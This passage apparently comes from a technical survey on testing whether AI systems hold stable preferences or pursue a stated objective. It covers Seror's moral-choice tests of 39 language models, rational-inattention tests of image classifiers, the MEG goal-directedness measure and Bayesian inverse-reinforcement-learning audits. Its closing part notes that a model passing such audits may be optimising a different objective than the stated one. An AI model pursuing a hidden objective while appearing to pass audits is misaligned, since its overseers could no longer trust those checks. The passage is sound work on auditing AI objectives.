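Seror (2024), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, used random choice as the null hypothesis, as Cherchye and colleagues did for shoppers. He tested 39 models on five moral statements, one of which was that withholding the truth is acceptable if it prevents emotional harm. In each of 160 rounds, a model chose from a list of 100 responses, each of which scored all five statements from 0 to 5. All the responses in a list satisfied the same budget equation, so moving towards agreement on one statement meant compromising on another.

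A list of 100 might omit the response that a consistent model would prefer, so the exact test could wrongly reject that model. Seror therefore compared each model's efficiency index with those of 1,000 simulated records of random choices from the same lists. This comparison also helps detect models that answered "Option 1" throughout, as several did, because the lists were random and always choosing the first option therefore amounts to choosing at random.

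Of the 39 models, two passed at the 1% level, seven at the 5% level and nine at the 10% level. If all of them had chosen at random, about two would have passed at the 5% level, and the chance of seven or more passing would have been about 0.3%, assuming independence between models. So some of the seven probably have fairly stable preferences, but one or two may have passed by luck, and the test cannot show which. As with the shoppers, the significance level limits the rate of false passes only among those that choose at random.

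A simple rule could again account for the passes. Seror estimated each model's ideal answers, and for the seven they all lay between 2.2 and 3.06, near the neutral 2.5. If a model always chose the most neutral response on the list, its choices would fit a utility function and it should pass easily. That would be a stable preference of a sort, but hardly the "moral mind" of the paper's title. Seror also cautions that coherent answers may be surface mimicry of moral talk.

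The efficiency index can also equal 1 when choices are inconsistent, which matters for designs with whole-number prices. Suppose a program's camera hours cost 1 on each line on the first day, and it buys one hour for toys and three for aircraft parts. The next day a toy hour costs 2, and it buys three hours for toys and one for aircraft parts. Both purchases cost 4 at the first day's prices, so the first day's choice reveals a weak preference for the first purchase. On the second day the program spends 7 when the first purchase would have cost 5, which reveals a strict preference for the second purchase and contradicts the first day's choice. Lowering the required efficiency by any amount breaks the tie and removes the cycle, so the index is 1. Andrews proves that such cases have probability zero if prices vary continuously at random, the agent exhausts its budget, and each choice depends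 only on its own prices and income. Seror's prices are all 1 or 2, so an index of 1 in his data would not guarantee consistency. His cap on false passes still holds because the simulated records also contain ties.

### Image classifiers and costly attention

An image classifier does much the same job as the sorting program. The picture's true class is the state and the label is the action, so the action policy can be calculated by counting how often the network gives each label to each class. *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification* (2021) applies NIAS and NIAC to a set of these networks. Each network is treated as an environment with its own utility, and all of them share one cost of acquiring information.

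The utilities are unknown here, as the stopping costs were in the YouTube study, so even a network barely better than guessing passes. A network that has memorised every picture and never errs also passes, unless the observer requires a positive margin. A feasible solution can summarise the networks' mistakes compactly, but finding one is not evidence that they trade accuracy against effort.

It is also hard to say what resources such a network uses for attention, because a standard classifier performs the same computation on every picture, whether the penalty for a mistake is 2 or 6. Any trade-off happened earlier, when somebody chose the network's size and training time.

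Language models that write out their reasoning before they answer suit the inequalities better, because they can write more for a harder or more important question. Suppose the instructions state a loss of 2 per mistake for toys and 6 for aircraft parts. The model gets 80% of toy parts right after 400 words of reasoning and 90% of aircraft parts right after 500. As before, the more accurate strategy must carry a penalty between 0.2 and 0.6 higher than the other, so any penalty from 0.002 to 0.006 per word explains this behaviour. Because the losses are fixed in advance, a model can fail this version of the test. It would fail if it wrote more words about aircraft parts but labelled them less accurately, since no positive penalty per word would explain that.

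But the losses exist only as words in a prompt. A student promised 30 dollars has a real stake, while a language model receives nothing whatever it answers. Wang and colleagues found that removing the hypothetical payments barely changed the consistency of their four models, and that Qwen became less consistent as the stakes rose. A rejection may therefore mean that the model attends badly to what matters, or that the stated losses are not part of its objective. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) raises the same problem for budget tests, where the prompt is only an analogue of a budget and the generated text an analogue of a purchase.

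### How well an objective predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from a stated utility function $U$ and ask how much it helps to predict what a system does. They do not want to assume that the system is good at pursuing $U$. So for every level of expected utility that some policy could attain, they take the most random policy that attains it. These "maximum entropy" policies form a set $\Pi_U$, which covers every degree of competence. The goal-directedness of a policy $\pi$ is the predictive accuracy of the best of them:

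$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\;\mathbb E_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t\Bigl(\ln\pi'(a_t|s_t)-\ln\frac1A\Bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $A$ is the number of available actions. The second term is the accuracy of a uniform guess, so a system that acts uniformly at random scores zero.

For the sorting program, suppose the stated losses are 2 for toys and 6 for aircraft parts, both lines are equally busy, and the program sees each part clearly but labels with some randomness. Every policy in $\Pi_U$ then has log-odds of a correct label proportional to the loss. A program with 80% accuracy on toys and 90% on aircraft parts scores 0.27 per label, compared with $\ln2=0.69$ for perfect labelling. Reversing the accuracies lowers the score to 0.19, so the measure penalises the misplaced priorities that NIAC detects. Unlike NIAC, however, it gives a score rather than a pass-or-fail result, and its definition sets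 no threshold for failure.

The score is also the same for $U$ and its negative, because $\Pi_U$ includes policies that attain very low utility and so is the same set for both. A program that mislabels 90% of all parts therefore scores the same as one that labels 90% correctly. This is the same problem as Armstrong and Mindermann's perfectly incompetent program, and it is easy to fix by checking the utility the program attains as well as its score.

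The formula leads to a test against random behaviour. The observer fixes one policy $\pi'$ from the set in advance and computes how many times more probable it makes the recorded actions than uniform guessing does. For a random system this ratio averages 1, so it reaches 20 at most 5% of the time. Since $\ln 20$ is about 3, a dozen labels would typically be enough to reach 20 for the careful program, and about 16 for the one with reversed priorities. Random systems are easy to exclude this way, but both programs pass, and so would a lookup table with the same frequencies. To control the other error, the observer would again have to name the alternatives that matter, such as a rival objective, and check that they predict the record worse than $\pi'$ does.

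MacDermott and colleagues compute the policies for a Markov decision process by working backwards from the last step, so the observer must know how the environment responds to every action. This is realistic for a small simulated world, but much less so for a language model that browses the web or writes software.

### Audits that infer the objective

An observer who has no stated objective to test can try to infer one. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) applies Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to language models. Most methods return a single best estimate of the reward, but this one produces a posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each candidate reward given the model's behaviour. The audit first infers the posterior, then tracks how it narrows as evidence arrives, and finally fine-tunes a model on the inferred reward to check whether it leads to suitable behaviour.

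A distribution over rewards represents the uncertainty better than a single reward, because many rewards fit the same behaviour. But a narrow posterior shows only that few rewards remain plausible if the assumed model of the agent is right. For the program that labels 90% of toy parts and 80% of aircraft parts correctly, the usual model of random mistakes, with the randomness weight set to 1, gives best-fitting losses of 2.2 for toys and 1.4 for aircraft parts. After 10,000 parts per line, the posterior would put each loss within about 0.07 of these values with 95% probability. If a scratched lens over the aircraft line caused the extra mistakes there, the posterior would narrow just as quickly around the wrong answer.

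The fine-tuning stage is a stronger check because it could fail. If a model trained on the inferred reward behaves quite differently from the audited model, the inference has missed something. If it behaves similarly, the inferred reward is sufficient to produce the behaviour, but the audited model may still not be pursuing that reward. Neither stage by itself gives a false acceptance rate. An observer could estimate one by running the audit on models trained with known rewards, including some that differ from the stated reward, and counting how often the models trained on those different rewards pass.

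None of these studies tests a deployed system against its developer's stated objective with bounds on both error rates, partly because few developers have an objective specific enough to test. Developers usually train a language model by fitting a reward model to people's preferences between answers, and as *The Alignment Auditor* points out, this leaves the underlying objective opaque.

The best artificial systems to test are models trained on rewards that a computer can verify, such as whether code passes its checks. If every task is solvable, the regret under such a reward is the failure rate, so an observer could apply the earlier regret test with a tolerance and limit both Type-I and Type-II errors. But a model can fail the regret test because the tasks are too hard for it, and a model that passes may be optimising a different objective that the same code also achieves.
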